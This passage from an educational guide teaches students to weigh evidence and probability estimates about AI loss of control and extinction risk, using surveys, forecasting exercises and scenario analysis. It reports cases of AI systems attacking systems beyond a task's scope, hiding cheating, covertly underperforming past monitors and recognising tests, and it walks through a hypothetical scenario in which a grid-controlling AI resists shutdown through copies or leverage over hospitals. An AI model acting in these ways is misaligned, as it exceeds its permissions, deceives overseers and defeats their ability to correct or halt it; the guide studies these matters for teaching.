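Nobody has observed damage of this kind or produced it in an experiment, so the case for it comes from theory. In the CNN report that Scripps News carried, Nate Soares argues that an escaped system would by default make the world one where people could not survive if it did not care about them and had any goal that more computers would help it achieve. He says it would not need to hate anyone. Thomas Larsen, a researcher at the AI Futures Project, adds that a much more capable system could trick a human into helping it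 in the physical world.

The critics doubt the physical steps. Eric Xing points out that plans for chemical weapons have long been public, yet laws and supply controls have kept such weapons rare. Heidy Khlaaf notes that nuclear facilities do not connect to the public internet. Herbert Lin, a Stanford researcher on the *Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists*' security board, thinks that AI amplifies the risk of nuclear war but that the material danger still comes from the weapons.

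Soares answers that a sufficiently capable system could develop its own technology and would not need existing weapons. So the disagreement is largely about whether intelligence can overcome shortages of materials, equipment and time. Students can learn very little about that from the incidents of 2026, because all the damage was to computer systems.

### The five-claim table

Students can build the table below themselves by placing each piece of evidence in it. Debating the placements is useful, particularly for the incidents that happened during tests.

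| Claim | Observed in use | Constructed experiments | Trends and theory | What counts against it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI does long tasks unsupervised | Staff used a long-running model (OpenAI) | Success half the time on tasks of up to 27 human hours (Kinniment and colleagues) | 89 to 272 hours after a year, if a doubling time holds | Shorter tasks in companies' real work (Naam) |
| It pursues unintended goals | Models attacked real systems during tests (Anthropic) | Simulated attacks outside the task's scope (Financial Express) | Training can produce misaligned goals (Independent International Scientific Panel on AI) | No goals beyond the assigned task (Anthropic) |
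| It hides this | Agents tried to hide cheating (Independent International Scientific Panel on AI) | 10% of items completed against 16% (ITHome) | More capable systems may conceal more | No concealment in four incidents (Anthropic) |
| Safeguards fail to catch it | Monitors missed underperformance (thezvi) | One type of monitor missed a past incident (Anthropic) | Models increasingly recognise tests (Transformer) | Tests stopped a release (Mint) |
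| The damage is global and irreversible | Nothing | Nothing | Arguments by Soares and Larsen (Scripps News) | Physical obstacles and existing controls (Scripps News) |

A full row does not establish the strongest form of a claim. The concealment row, for example, has an entry in every column, but none of them shows a system hiding a long-term plan to escape control.

### The wording of official assessments

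The latest International AI Safety Report, from February 2026, is a useful model of careful wording. Bengio and colleagues separate risks from the most advanced AI that are "already materialising, with documented harms" from those that "remain more uncertain but could be severe if they materialise". A full loss of control clearly belongs in the second group, although there is now evidence for several of its components. The report places loss of control among malfunctions, next to ordinary reliability problems, and treats deliberate misuse separately.

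Bengio and colleagues also separate observation from inference when they discuss testing. They first report that models more commonly distinguish tests from real use and exploit loopholes in evaluations, then conclude that dangerous capabilities "could go undetected before deployment". Students can underline the observation, circle "could", and ask what evidence would justify replacing it with "do".

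The February report predates the summer's incidents. The UN panel's later press release, *Key Risk Factors for AI Loss of Control Came Together* (2026), has a more alarmed tone. Yoshua Bengio, who co-chairs the panel and chaired the February report, said that a misaligned goal, the capability to pursue it and an environment that allowed it had come together "in a real system, not a laboratory". However, the panel does not predict a severe loss of control, nor does it treat that uncertainty as evidence that systems will stay controllable. A teacher who quotes only Bengio would leave out this uncertainty.

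### Which claims can be tested now

Khlaaf's demand that scientific claims be open to disproof is fair, and it affects the five claims very differently.

The claim about long tasks is the easiest to test. If the time horizon stays near 27 hours throughout 2027, or if companies' own data show no growth in the work they hand over, the claim will look much weaker.

The claims about unintended goals and concealment first need to be worded so that evidence could disprove them. No result could disprove "AI sometimes pursues unintended goals", because a defender can always point to the next case. "Newer models leave the scope of their task more often than older ones under the same conditions" can be disproved, and the falling rates in Anthropic's simulation count against it. OpenAI's paired tasks offer a similar test for covert underperformance. They could have shown no gap, and for GPT-5.6 Sol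 they showed essentially none. However, a system that recognises the test may behave differently in it, so finding no problem is weaker evidence than finding one.

Researchers can test a specific safeguard by replaying known failures and counting how many it catches, but they cannot test it against systems that do not exist yet.

Khlaaf's objection is strongest against the claim of global and irreversible damage, since nobody would be left to record an event that confirmed it. The claim also gives no date, so waiting can't disprove it. Researchers can still test some of what it depends on, such as whether isolated systems stay isolated and how quickly operators can halt one that misbehaves. In its report, CNN applies the same method to Elon Musk's plans for Mars by checking whether SpaceX has a working vehicle or a lander. An untestable claim may still be true, and whether to act before the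 evidence arrives is a question for lessons on precaution.

### When a claim changes category

"There were a number of concerns that were only theoretical until this year," Bengio said in Transformer's *Yoshua Bengio* when the February report came out. Concealment shows how the evidence for such a concern can change over time. In 2025 OpenAI and Apollo Research built simulated situations to look for "covert actions", which they defined as deliberately withholding or distorting task-relevant information. They found them in models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic, so the claim now had evidence from constructed experiments. In 2026 the Hugging Face incident and OpenAI's records of employees' use added cases that nobody had arranged.

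The new evidence justifies moving only the narrower claim that AI systems sometimes withhold or misreport things about their work. Before students move a claim to another column, they should rewrite it to match the new evidence and leave the rest of the original claim where it was.

A claim can also move from extrapolation to measurement. According to Antena 3's *Deepfake-urile se răspândesc, iar companionii AI devin tot mai populari*, the February report suggested that AI could handle software tasks of several hours by 2027 and several days by 2030 if task length kept doubling every seven months. METR measured up to 27 hours before the end of 2026. The comparison is loose because METR counts tasks that a model completes half the time, while the report's early-2026 figure of about half an hour was for tasks that agents complete reliably.

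Evidence can also weaken an entry or change what it means. A student who wrote "the models thought it was a simulation" in July 2026 would have had to correct it in September, although the events were the same. Dating each entry makes such corrections easy to see. Anthropic has since agreed to give METR wide access for an independent investigation of the incidents, which may change the interpretation again.

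## Teaching probability estimates and the words for them

Global and irreversible damage is the claim with the least direct evidence, yet schools received it with a percentage attached. Hubinger's estimate of more than 10% looks like the figures students know from weather forecasts and medicine leaflets, but it is a different kind of number. Students need to understand the difference before they can judge the estimate.

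### What the percentage means

A car insurer's 2% accident risk for a driver is a frequency, because about 2 in 100 similar drivers had an accident in the past. Extinction from AI has no such record, and counting the deaths AI has caused so far would not help much. In *Eight reasons that existential risk estimates are so uncertain*, titotal points out that there are too few deaths for a good trendline, and that a trendline would describe today's AI rather than the future systems that worry people.

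A probability of extinction is a degree of belief, meaning how strongly a person expects something given what they know. Students can find their own degrees of belief with an imaginary wheel that is partly red. They choose between two bets for the same prize, one that wins if it snows on the last day of term and one that wins if the wheel stops on red. They then change the share of red until they don't care which bet they get. If that happens at 30% red, their degree of belief in snow is 30%.

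The wheel works less well for extinction, because nobody would be alive to collect the prize. Paul Christiano, an AI alignment researcher, ran into this problem when looking for bets with Eliezer Yudkowsky, who has warned about advanced AI for decades. Under one proposal in Christiano's *IMO challenge bet with Eliezer* (2022), Yudkowsky could win only once the end of the world looked close.

Degrees of belief still have to be consistent with each other. Someone who thinks extinction by 2050 is more likely than extinction by 2100 has made a mistake, whatever happens later.

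### The main surveys and panels

Most published figures come from expert elicitation, a structured way of asking specialists for their probabilities. The best-known example is a series of surveys by the research group AI Impacts. *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (Grace, Stewart and colleagues, 2024) reports answers from 2,778 researchers who had published at six leading AI venues. About 15% of those contacted in autumn 2023 took part. Each respondent saw one of three wordings of a question about extinction.

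AI Impacts repeated the survey in December 2024 but did not publish the results until September 2026. Portfolio's *Nem csak a techcégek lázadói félnek* (2026), a Hungarian news article, reports a 10% response rate and 1,580 people in the final analysis. It adds that staff of the leading AI companies are probably under-represented, because those companies now publish less at the venues AI Impacts draws on.

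Forecasting Research Institute's *Announcing "Forecasting Existential Risks"* describes the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament, in which 169 participants tried to persuade one another between June and October 2022. Some were specialists in fields relevant to existential risk, and the others were "superforecasters", people with a record of accurate short-term predictions. Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, two computer scientists who are critical of probability estimates for AI existential risk, call the tournament the best exercise of its kind and discuss its results in AI as Normal Technology's *AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy*.

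The Forecasting Research Institute now also runs the Longitudinal Expert AI Panel (LEAP), which by the institute's own count has over 300 experts, 60 superforecasters and 1,400 members of the public. The institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* describes how the panel sometimes returns to an old question so researchers can see whether views have changed. The panel's ninth round, held in May and June 2026, covered catastrophes, and the institute's *Forecasting Major Risks from AI* gives the results.

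| Who answered, and when | What they estimated | Median |
|---|---|---|
| 1,321 AI researchers, 2023 (Grace and colleagues) | Future AI advances cause human extinction or similarly permanent and severe disempowerment | 5% |
| 661 AI researchers, 2023 (Grace and colleagues) | Human inability to control future advanced AI causes that outcome | 10% |
| 655 AI researchers, 2023 (Grace and colleagues) | Future AI advances cause that outcome within 100 years | 5% |
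| AI researchers, December 2024 (Portfolio) | Future AI advances cause that outcome, with no date | 10% |
| AI experts, 2022 (AI as Normal Technology) | AI causes human extinction by 2100 | 3% |
| Superforecasters, 2022 (AI as Normal Technology) | AI causes human extinction by 2100 | 0.38% |
| LEAP experts, 2026 (Forecasting Research Institute) | By 2100, an AI-related catastrophe kills over 10% of humanity within five years, if AI progress is slow | 2% |
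| LEAP experts, 2026 (Forecasting Research Institute) | The same catastrophe, if AI progress is rapid | 10% |

Individual estimates are spread very widely around the medians. In the 2022 tournament, a quarter of the AI experts gave 0.25% or less and a quarter gave 12% or more. Hanania's *Which Experts Should You Trust on AI Doom?* gives the corresponding figures for the December 2024 survey as 1% and 25%.

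The reported figure also depends on which average is used. In the first row of the table, the median is 5% but the mean is 16.2%, because a minority of very high answers raises the mean. Two newspapers could therefore correctly report "5%" and "16%" from the same answers. A class can reproduce the effect by writing its own estimates on the board and calculating both averages.

### How the wording changes the answer

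Students can find an apparent inconsistency for themselves in the first two rows of the table. Loss of control is one way AI could cause extinction, so extinction through loss of control cannot be more likely than extinction from AI in general. Yet the median answer from researchers who saw the narrower question was twice as high. Each researcher answered at most one version, so no individual gave contradictory answers. Mentioning a particular cause may have made the outcome easier to imagine, though the survey did not test that explanation.

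Questions about timing show a bigger effect. Grace and colleagues asked some researchers when machines would be able to do every task better and more cheaply than people, and asked others the same question about every occupation. The combined forecasts reached a 50% chance in 2047 for tasks and 2116 for occupations, although the two events sound nearly the same. The gap was smaller but still 56 years in the December 2024 survey. The order of the questions may explain some of it, since the people asked about occupations had first thought about particular jobs, such as surgeon and lorry driver.

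In the most extreme case, a study related to the 2022 tournament, college graduates' estimates of existential risk from AI differed by a factor of nearly a million depending on how the researchers asked. Grace and colleagues cite the study as a warning about their own results. Estimates were far lower when the question included the odds of other rare events. Most people have little feel for the difference between one in a thousand and one in a million, and a few familiar odds give them something to compare with. Teachers can easily try this in class by handing out two versions of a question sheet, one with the comparison odds and one without.

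Scientific American's *AI Survey Exaggerates Apocalyptic Risks* objected to how AI Impacts framed its questions. AI Impacts' *FAQ* replied that everyone who finished the survey had considered something like extinction in two different ways, and that four wordings all produced medians of 5% or 10%. This is a good answer to the charge that one loaded question produced the result. However, all four wordings asked directly for a percentage, without the comparison odds that changed the graduates' answers so much. Grace and colleagues think their respondents' training may protect them from an effect that large.

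Probability estimates also depend heavily on how bad an outcome must be to count. LEAP's experts gave a median of 62% for an AI-driven event by 2050 that kills at least 50 people or does $100 billion of damage. For a catastrophe that kills more than a tenth of humanity by the same year, they gave 1% if AI progress is slow and 5% if it is rapid. IDM's *AI Risks Could Turn Catastrophic by 2030, Experts Warn* describes an MIT study in which 272 experts judged 18 of 24 kinds of AI risk more than 10% likely to cause a catastrophe by 2030. The study counted more than a million deaths as a catastrophe, but also $100 billion in losses or civilisation-scale damage to democracy or privacy. A student who compares a "10% chance of catastrophe" with a "10% chance of extinction" is therefore comparing the chances of very different outcomes.

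LEAP's figures for catastrophe are also conditional, meaning that each one assumes something about how AI develops. Suppose a student accepts 2% for slow progress and 10% for rapid progress, and for simplicity treats those as the only possibilities. If both are equally likely, the overall figure is 6%. If rapid progress has a one in four chance, the overall figure is 4%. Quoting the 10% alone leaves out the assumption that progress is rapid.

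Some estimates also depend on unstated assumptions about policy. A reader commenting on Hanania's article suspected that some optimistic forecasters expect governments to ban or restrict the technology. If so, citing their low estimates as a reason not to regulate would be circular.

Students should find the exact question behind any percentage before quoting it, because even professionals get the wording wrong. The Forecasting Research Institute had to correct its launch report on LEAP, and a comment under its *Introducing LEAP* traces the error to a question that asked panellists to predict other people's answers.

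### How the choice of respondents changes the answer

The superforecasters' median estimate in the 2022 tournament was about an eighth of the AI experts', and months of argument changed few minds. In a later project, the Forecasting Research Institute brought together 22 people who disagreed about AI risk. The concerned group, all specialists in relevant fields, put the chance of an AI-caused existential catastrophe by 2100 at 20%, while the sceptical group, mostly superforecasters, put it at 0.12%. An average across both groups could fall almost anywhere between those figures, depending on how many people from each were invited.

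Survey results also depend on who chooses to enter a field and who chooses to reply. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026), a review of forecasting methods, warns that surveys of AI researchers may over-represent people who are optimistic about what the field can achieve. That could make the predicted dates for powerful AI earlier, but it could either raise or lower the level of worry reported. In *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI*, the journal version of the 2023 survey, Sandkühler, Stewart and colleagues report that most groups of researchers responded at similar rates. This is reassuring about the groups they could compare, but it doesn't show whether worried people were more likely to reply.

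Some experts decline to give a number. The Swedish newspaper *Svenska Dagbladet* asked 50 Nordic researchers and experts about the risk of extinction, or a comparable permanent loss of control, before 2050. Omni's *Forskare är splittrade kring risken för möjlig AI-katastrof* reports that three mathematics professors put the risk between 60% and 80%, others considered it low, and a third group thought too little was known to estimate it. An average would leave out the third group. Students should also be free to say they can't estimate the risk, provided they explain what they would need to know.

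### Whether such numbers should guide policy

Narayanan and Kapoor argue that these estimates are too unreliable to guide public policy, because a government that restricts people's freedom owes them reasons they can examine. In their view, a forecaster could justify an extinction estimate to a sceptic in only a few ways, and none of them works for AI. They do not object in principle to giving unique events a probability.

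One way to estimate a probability is to use past cases, as insurers do. Forecasters have tried animal extinctions and the industrial revolution, but we can't infer from either whether people will build superintelligent AI or lose control of it. Another way is to use a theory. Scientists can estimate the risk from large asteroids without having seen one hit because they know how often small ones do, and physics connects an asteroid's size to the damage. Nobody has an equivalent theory of how AI and its regulation will develop, so forecasters have to rely on their own judgement. Narayanan and Kapoor read the explanations that tournament participants gave and found much the same speculation that anyone might offer.

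A forecaster might still ask to be trusted on their record. The reply is mathematical and works well with older students. The Brier score squares the gap between the stated probability and the outcome, which counts as 1 if the event happens and 0 if it does not, so lower scores are better. Suppose an exact forecaster always states the true probability, and a cautious one does the same but never goes below 1%. The cautious forecaster would put a one-in-a-million risk at 1%, which is ten thousand times too high.

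A forecaster who never goes below 1% scores almost the same as one who always gives the exact probability. When the true probability p is below 1%, saying 1% adds (0.01 − p)², at most 0.0001, to the expected penalty. If true probabilities are spread evenly between 0 and 1, only one event in a hundred is that rare, so the cautious forecaster's average extra penalty over all questions is about 0.0000003. Luck affects the scores far more than this. Narayanan and Kapoor calculate that the exact forecaster would need on the order of a trillion questions to have a 95% chance of scoring better.

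That figure assumes the forecasters answer different questions. If they answered the same ones, most of the luck would cancel out, and tens of thousands of questions might be enough. But the first report on the 2022 tournament's accuracy covered only 38 resolved questions, so the practical conclusion doesn't change.

Narayanan and Kapoor also think the published estimates are probably too high, because people who believe AI will change the world are more likely to become AI researchers, and people worried about existential risk are more likely to take up forecasting. This part of their case is weaker. They acknowledge reasons why forecasters might underestimate the risk but leave them out, arguing that people who want restrictions have to justify their numbers. That may be a fair rule for political debate, but it doesn't show whether the estimates are too high.

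Aryeh Englander raised a related objection in a comment on the newsletter, then called AI Snake Oil. Narayanan and Kapoor say that restricting AI development would probably increase existential risk. Englander asked how they could be confident of that if nobody can estimate the risk reliably. Narayanan and Kapoor had promised to defend the claim in a later essay, but their argument that risk estimates are unreliable does not support it.

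Another reply is that people who avoid numbers still make the judgement. A minister who says the risk is "too remote to bother with" has made an estimate, and nobody can tell whether it means 1% or one in a million. Narayanan and Kapoor's own example partly supports this. Lina Khan, then chair of the US Federal Trade Commission, called herself a techno-optimist because she put the chance of AI catastrophe at only 15%, which bewildered experts. They use the story to show that people interpret the same number very differently, but experts who had heard only the word "optimist" would not have noticed the disagreement.

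So their argument is a good reason not to treat any one of these percentages as a measurement. It is a less convincing reason to keep the numbers out of a classroom, because students benefit from knowing about the spread between 0.12% and 20%. Policymakers also have other options. Lohn (2026) argues in *Beyond P(doom) for AI Risk* that analysts can describe uncertainty with tools other than probabilities.

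### Track records on AI progress

Anyone can check a short-term forecast once its date has passed. In October, Todd (2026) checked 18 months of AI forecasts, including his own, in *AI wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*. Most predicted slower progress than occurred. Superforecasters and the public underestimated progress the most, AI experts underestimated it less, and the heads of AI companies slightly overestimated it.

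Todd had predicted that AI would score 32% on FrontierMath, a set of very hard mathematics problems, by the end of 2026, but it had scored 94% by September. In the December 2024 survey, researchers' median estimate for when AI would solve a famous open problem in mathematics was about 2054, but in September 2026 OpenAI published an AI system's solution to one, the Navier–Stokes problem. But most forecasters, including Todd, expected no large effects on employment or economic growth by now, and he thinks they were right.

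Not every forecasting record shows the same bias. Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress* found that the median forecasts in its own survey were mostly good. The median forecast for FrontierMath was 40% and the actual result was 40.7%, though forecasters underestimated progress on a cybersecurity test by 20 points. Asterisk's *Through a Glass Darkly* later judged the 2016 AI Impacts survey's overall picture of progress "just right".

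Some well-known forecasts about AI gave dates that were too early. In 2016 Geoffrey Hinton, who later won a Nobel Prize for his work on neural networks, predicted that computers would replace radiologists within about five years. Townhall's *The 'Godfather of AI' Was Wrong About What AI Would Do* (2026) quotes him explaining why this was "way early". He said that cheaper readings led hospitals to do more scans, and that he had based his idea of the job on one former student who only read scans and never talked to people. He was mostly wrong about hospitals and their staff. AI tools for reading scans did arrive, and by his count about a hundred are now approved.

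Christiano's bet with Yudkowsky is a good classroom example because both stated their probabilities in advance. They estimated the chance that AI would be able to win a gold medal at the International Mathematical Olympiad, a contest for school students, in any year from 2022 to 2025. Christiano put it at less than 8% and Yudkowsky at more than 16%. AI reached gold level in July 2025.

A single surprise does not prove that Christiano's 8% was unreasonable, though students often conclude that he was simply wrong. Things that a well-calibrated forecaster puts at 8% should happen about one time in twelve. The outcome does favour Yudkowsky, who gave it twice the probability. Under the rule Christiano proposed, someone who had trusted the two equally beforehand would give Yudkowsky twice the weight afterwards. A failure by AI would have moved the balance towards Christiano by only about a tenth,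 because 92% and 84% are so close. Christiano later added that changing one's mind much less would also be reasonable, since neither of them had studied the question carefully.

### Why this record does not validate extinction estimates

Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong* compared the accuracy of participants in the 2022 tournament on the 38 resolved questions with their estimates of various long-term risks. The correlations were all close to zero, so the most accurate participants were neither more nor less worried than the rest. This is some evidence against the argument that forecasters who underestimated AI's abilities must also have underestimated the danger.

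The same report weakens one of Narayanan and Kapoor's points. They say that if anyone's estimates deserve weight, forecasting specialists' do, since past research found them more accurate than subject experts. On the resolved questions, superforecasters and subject experts were almost equally accurate overall. On AI progress the superforecasters did worse, giving an average probability of 9.7% to what happened on four benchmarks, compared with 24.6% for the experts. They gave olympiad gold by 2025 a 2.3% chance, and the experts gave it 8.6%. So neither the superforecasters' lower extinction estimate nor the experts' higher one is backed by a better forecasting record.

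Capability is only one part of an extinction estimate. The forecaster must also judge whether capable systems will have dangerous goals, whether safeguards will work and how people will respond, much as Hinton needed to know about hospitals as well as computers. Joseph Carlsmith makes these judgements explicit by breaking the risk into separate steps. A good record of forecasting test scores is little evidence of skill at the other parts. A student who learns that most forecasts of AI's abilities were too low has a reason to expect powerful AI sooner, and for some people that will raise the estimate of extinction. The size of the increase depends on parts of the argument that no benchmark has tested.

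Christiano's later views show why the two questions need separate treatment. In September 2026, Chivers reported in *Top AI pioneers reaffirm Anthropic researcher's human extinction warning* that Christiano now sees "meaningful risk" of a catastrophic and irreversible loss of control in the very near term. The olympiad forecast is not a good reason to dismiss or believe this warning.

### Words for likelihood and confidence

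Many teachers will prefer words to percentages. The best-known attempt to fix what such words mean comes from the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC), which assesses climate research for governments. Its 2010 guidance note gives authors this scale:

| Term | Probability |
|---|---|
| Virtually certain | 99–100% |
| Very likely | 90–100% |
| Likely | 66–100% |
| About as likely as not | 33–66% |
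| Unlikely | 0–33% |
| Very unlikely | 0–10% |
| Exceptionally unlikely | 0–1% |

The panel has a separate scale for confidence, which runs from very low to very high. Confidence depends on how much good evidence there is and how far it agrees. For example, anyone can make the likelihood statement "This coin is about as likely as not to land heads" with very high confidence. A statement about AI and extinction would have low confidence at best, because the evidence is thin and experts disagree. Under the panel's guidance, when the processes behind an outcome are poorly understood, authors should describe the evidence and the agreement without assigning even a confidence level. Followed strictly, this guidance would probably rule out giving AI extinction a likelihood term at all.

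Readers tend to interpret the scale's terms as closer to 50% than its designers intended. Budescu, Broomell and Por (2009), in *Improving Communication of Uncertainty in the Reports of the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change*, gave volunteers sentences from a climate report and asked what probability each one conveyed. Their answers were too low for "very likely" and too high for "very unlikely", and many made these errors even with the official definitions available. Printing the numbers beside the words brought their answers closer to the intended meaning. Budescu and other colleagues found a similar pattern across 24 countries in 2014. A handout should therefore say "very unlikely (less than 10%)" every time, rather than define the term only in a key at the back.

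Some teachers worry that they will lose the class's trust if they admit uncertainty. Van der Bles, van der Linden and colleagues (2020), in *The effects of communicating uncertainty on public trust in facts and numbers*, ran five experiments, including one on the BBC News website. Giving a numerical range around a figure reduced trust only slightly, if at all. Vague statements that the figure might be higher or lower reduced it more. The experiments used figures such as unemployment, where a true value exists and the uncertainty is modest, so the results may not apply to a range as wide as 0.12% to 20%. Still, they suggest that saying "estimates run from about 0.1% to 20%" is less likely to reduce trust than saying "nobody really knows".

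Teachers need to address severity separately, because words for likelihood don't describe how bad an outcome would be. On the IPCC's scale, a 5% chance of human extinction is correctly called "very unlikely", but many pupils will take that to mean "nothing to worry about". A 5% chance that an aeroplane will crash is also "very unlikely", yet few people would board it. The IPCC discusses "low-likelihood, high-impact" outcomes separately, and teachers can do the same.

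A teacher might tell a class of 15-year-olds: "In a 2023 survey, the middle answer from AI researchers was a 5% chance that AI causes human extinction or something similarly permanent. The climate panel's scale would call that very unlikely (less than 10%), but the outcome would be as bad as any could be. We should have little confidence in the number because experts disagree and there are no past cases." This is longer than "experts say 5%", but it states the likelihood, severity and confidence separately.

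### A scored exercise

Students learn more about probabilities by making forecasts and getting some of them wrong. They can do this with questions about AI that will have an answer before the end of term.

In a quick warm-up that shows why practice helps, students give a range that they are 90% sure contains some quantity. Carlini set questions like this for readers of his website in *Forecasting AI 2025 update*. On one question, the ranges were so narrow and so far apart that at most half of the people could be right, even though anyone could have answered "between 0 and 100".

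The main exercise needs questions whose answers nobody can dispute afterwards. Each should specify a date and the person or source that will settle it. One example is "By 31 March 2027, will METR publish a time horizon above 50 hours for a public model?" Starting from 27 hours in late November, the time horizon would pass 50 hours in late February if it doubled every 3.6 months, but not until late May if it doubled every 7 months. Students therefore have to decide which trend to believe and whether METR will publish in time.

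A question from LEAP shows why the exact wording of a forecast matters. It asked when the United States, the United Kingdom or the European Union would restrict the initial public release of an AI system on safety grounds. The US government suspended foreign nationals' access to two Anthropic models on 12 June 2026, but this did not count because the models had already been released. A precise definition can also fail to capture the concept it is meant to define. Narayanan and Kapoor describe a forecasting site where people gave a 96% chance of "human-machine intelligence parity" before 2040, with parity defined by performance on graduate exams.

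The score is the squared difference between the forecast, written as a decimal, and the outcome, which counts as 1 if the event happened and 0 if it did not. An 80% forecast scores (0.8 − 1)² = 0.04 if the event happens and 0.8² = 0.64 if it does not. A 50% forecast scores 0.25 either way. Christiano's 8% scores about 0.85 and Yudkowsky's 16% about 0.71, so both would have done better by forecasting 50%.

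Here is how one student's results might look:

| Forecast | Did it happen? | Brier score |
|---|---|---|
| 80% | Yes | 0.04 |
| 80% | No | 0.64 |
| 30% | No | 0.09 |
| 95% | Yes | 0.0025 |
| 10% | No | 0.01 |

The average is about 0.16, which is better than 0.25, although one miss accounts for more than four-fifths of the total. With so few questions, luck could easily put the weaker of two forecasters ahead, so grading students on their scores would be unfair.

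The class can also work out when confident forecasts improve their scores. If events that a student puts at 80% happen 80% of the time, the average score is 0.8 × 0.04 + 0.2 × 0.64 = 0.16. If they happen only 60% of the time, the average is 0.28, which is worse than always saying 50%. The 80% forecasts do better only if the events happen more than 65% of the time. Students get the lowest expected score by stating the probability they actually believe, so exaggerating doesn't help.

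Teachers can compare students' forecasts with those of two simple rules, one predicting no change and the other predicting that the current trend will continue. Individual participants in the 2022 tournament did not beat either rule. The comparison should also include the class median, since taking the median of all participants' forecasts improved accuracy considerably in the tournament.

To check calibration, the class can collect every forecast of about 80% and count how many of the events happened, counting each event once. If 25 students all give 80% to the same question, they have forecast only one event, and its outcome is very little evidence of whether any of them is well calibrated.

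Extinction should stay off the score sheet because no one could ever record a result for it. Students who want to estimate its probability can write the estimate on a separate page, along with the outcome they mean, the date, and what they assume governments will do.

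## Using scenarios without presenting them as forecasts

Students can't check a prediction of human extinction against the outcome, but they can examine a scenario of how it might happen. The details in a scenario make an abstract risk concrete enough to discuss, but they also tend to make the scenario seem more likely than it is.

### What a scenario is good for

Take the story in which companies hand power grids to AI systems that later resist shutdown. Students can write it out as seven steps:

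1. AI systems become able to run a national power grid.
2. The grid company hands control to them.
3. The engineers who could run the grid by hand leave.
4. A system pursues something its operators did not intend.
5. Tests and monitoring miss this.
6. The operators try to switch the system off, and it prevents them.
7. Nobody can restore manual control.

The list helps students trace mechanisms. For example, a student who asks how a program could stop an engineer from shutting it down will find at least two answers. Copies may be running on other companies' computers, or the operators may not dare to cut the power because hospitals depend on the program.

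It also brings out assumptions. The third step depends on staffing rather than AI, and a company could avoid it by keeping some engineers and making them practise. Finally, students can rehearse decisions. Before the second step, a student playing the company's director has to say what the system must demonstrate to get control. Students can do all this without knowing how likely the story is.

### How detail misleads

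Adding a detail to a story cannot make it more probable. Every future in which an earthquake causes a flood is also a future with a flood, so a flood from any cause must be at least as likely as one caused by an earthquake. Psychologists call it the conjunction fallacy when people judge the more detailed story to be more likely.

Tversky and Kahneman (1983), in *Extensional Versus Intuitive Reasoning*, demonstrated the conjunction fallacy with a character called Linda, a bright, outspoken philosophy graduate who cares about social justice. They asked 142 undergraduates whether Linda was more likely to be a bank teller or a bank teller who is active in the feminist movement. Eighty-five percent chose the second, which can't be more likely because every feminist bank teller is also a bank teller.

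In 1982, Tversky and Kahneman asked 245 students about disasters in the following year. Half estimated the chance of a flood somewhere in North America that drowned more than 1,000 people, and their average answer was 2.2%. The other half estimated the chance of an earthquake in California causing such a flood, and their average was 3.1%.

At a conference in Istanbul, 115 people, most of them professional forecasters, made the same mistake. One group estimated the chance that the United States and the Soviet Union would suspend diplomatic relations in 1983, and gave an average of 0.14%. The other group estimated the chance that the Soviet Union would invade Poland and the two countries would suspend relations that year, and gave an average of 0.47%. The invasion supplied a reason for the break, which made the combined scenario easier to believe.

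Each forecaster saw only one version, so nobody contradicted themselves. A class that reads only one vivid AI scenario also has no plainer version to compare it with. The same effect may explain why AI researchers gave extinction through loss of control a higher median probability than extinction from AI in general.

Simply imagining an outcome can also make it seem more likely. In *The Effect of Imagining an Event on Expectations for the Event*, Carroll (1978) asked 97 undergraduates to imagine one of the two candidates winning the coming American presidential election. Those who imagined Jimmy Carter winning thought a Carter victory more likely than those who imagined Gerald Ford winning. In a second experiment, 93 undergraduates imagined a good or a bad season for a college football team. Those who imagined a good season more often predicted an invitation to a major end-of-season game,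 but predictions of the team's record did not show the same difference. Asking students to explain the imagined event as well made no further difference.

So starting a lesson with "Imagine it is 2035 and AI has taken over" is not neutral. A teacher could ask half the class to imagine that and the other half to imagine a 2035 in which people kept control, then have them swap. Carroll did not test whether imagining both outcomes cancels the effect, but the exercise at least avoids pushing every student in the same direction.

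Tversky and Kahneman found that people make far fewer conjunction errors when they estimate how many people out of 100 fit each description. A teacher can similarly ask, "Out of 100 futures in which a company hands over its grid, in how many does it also lose the engineers?"

### Chains of likely steps

Suppose a student thinks each of the seven power-grid steps is 80% likely, given that the earlier ones have happened. Every step then looks like a safe bet, but the chance of the whole sequence is 0.8 multiplied by itself seven times, which is about 21%. (The 80% is only there for the arithmetic and is not an estimate.)

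The condition "given that the earlier ones have happened" matters a great deal because steps in an AI scenario can share causes. If two friends are each on time for school on 80% of days and travel separately, both are on time on about 64% of days. If they take the same bus, the figure is close to 80%, because they are usually late or on time together. Similarly, if tests miss a problem, operators will probably also be slow to react to it.

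Students who have learned to multiply probabilities often make the opposite mistake, and dismiss a general claim because one story about it is unlikely. If five stories about how people could lose control of AI are mutually exclusive, and each has a 4% chance, the chance that one of them happens is 5 × 4%, or 20%. Showing that one story is very unlikely would remove at most 4 percentage points from that total. Similarly, Eric Xing's doubts about whether AI could make a virus count against one route to extinction, and the other routes need separate arguments.

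Adding probabilities can also mislead. TFD points out in *Disjunctive arguments can be a reverse multiple-stage fallacy* that anyone can make an event look likely by listing many routes to it and slightly overestimating each. If the five stories really deserve 2% each, the total is 10% rather than 20%. Adding overlapping stories also counts some futures twice. A student who says "there are so many ways it could go wrong" should therefore have to estimate the probability of each one and check that they exclude one another.

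### Carlsmith's six steps

*Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?* (2022) is the best-known attempt to estimate the probability of AI catastrophe by multiplying the probabilities of the argument's premises. Its author, Joseph Carlsmith, a philosopher then at the grant-maker Open Philanthropy, considered AI systems that make plans, understand what power would let them do, and outperform the best humans at some tasks that bring power. He broke the argument into six premises and gave each a probability, assuming the earlier ones were true.

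Open Philanthropy asked outside reviewers to assign their own probabilities to the same argument. Twelve published reviews give overall estimates from 0.00002%, by the philosopher David Thorstad, to more than 77%, by Nate Soares, with a median just under 3%. Carlsmith's *Superforecasting the premises in "Is power-seeking AI an existential risk"* later reported the medians from a group of superforecasters. The table compares some of these estimates, including those of Daniel Kokotajlo, who went on to co-write AI 2027.

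| Premise, by 2070 | Carlsmith | Kokotajlo | Thorstad | Superforecasters |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Building such systems becomes possible and affordable | 65% | 77% | 75% | 80% |
| There are strong incentives to build them | 80% | 90% | 20% | 90% |
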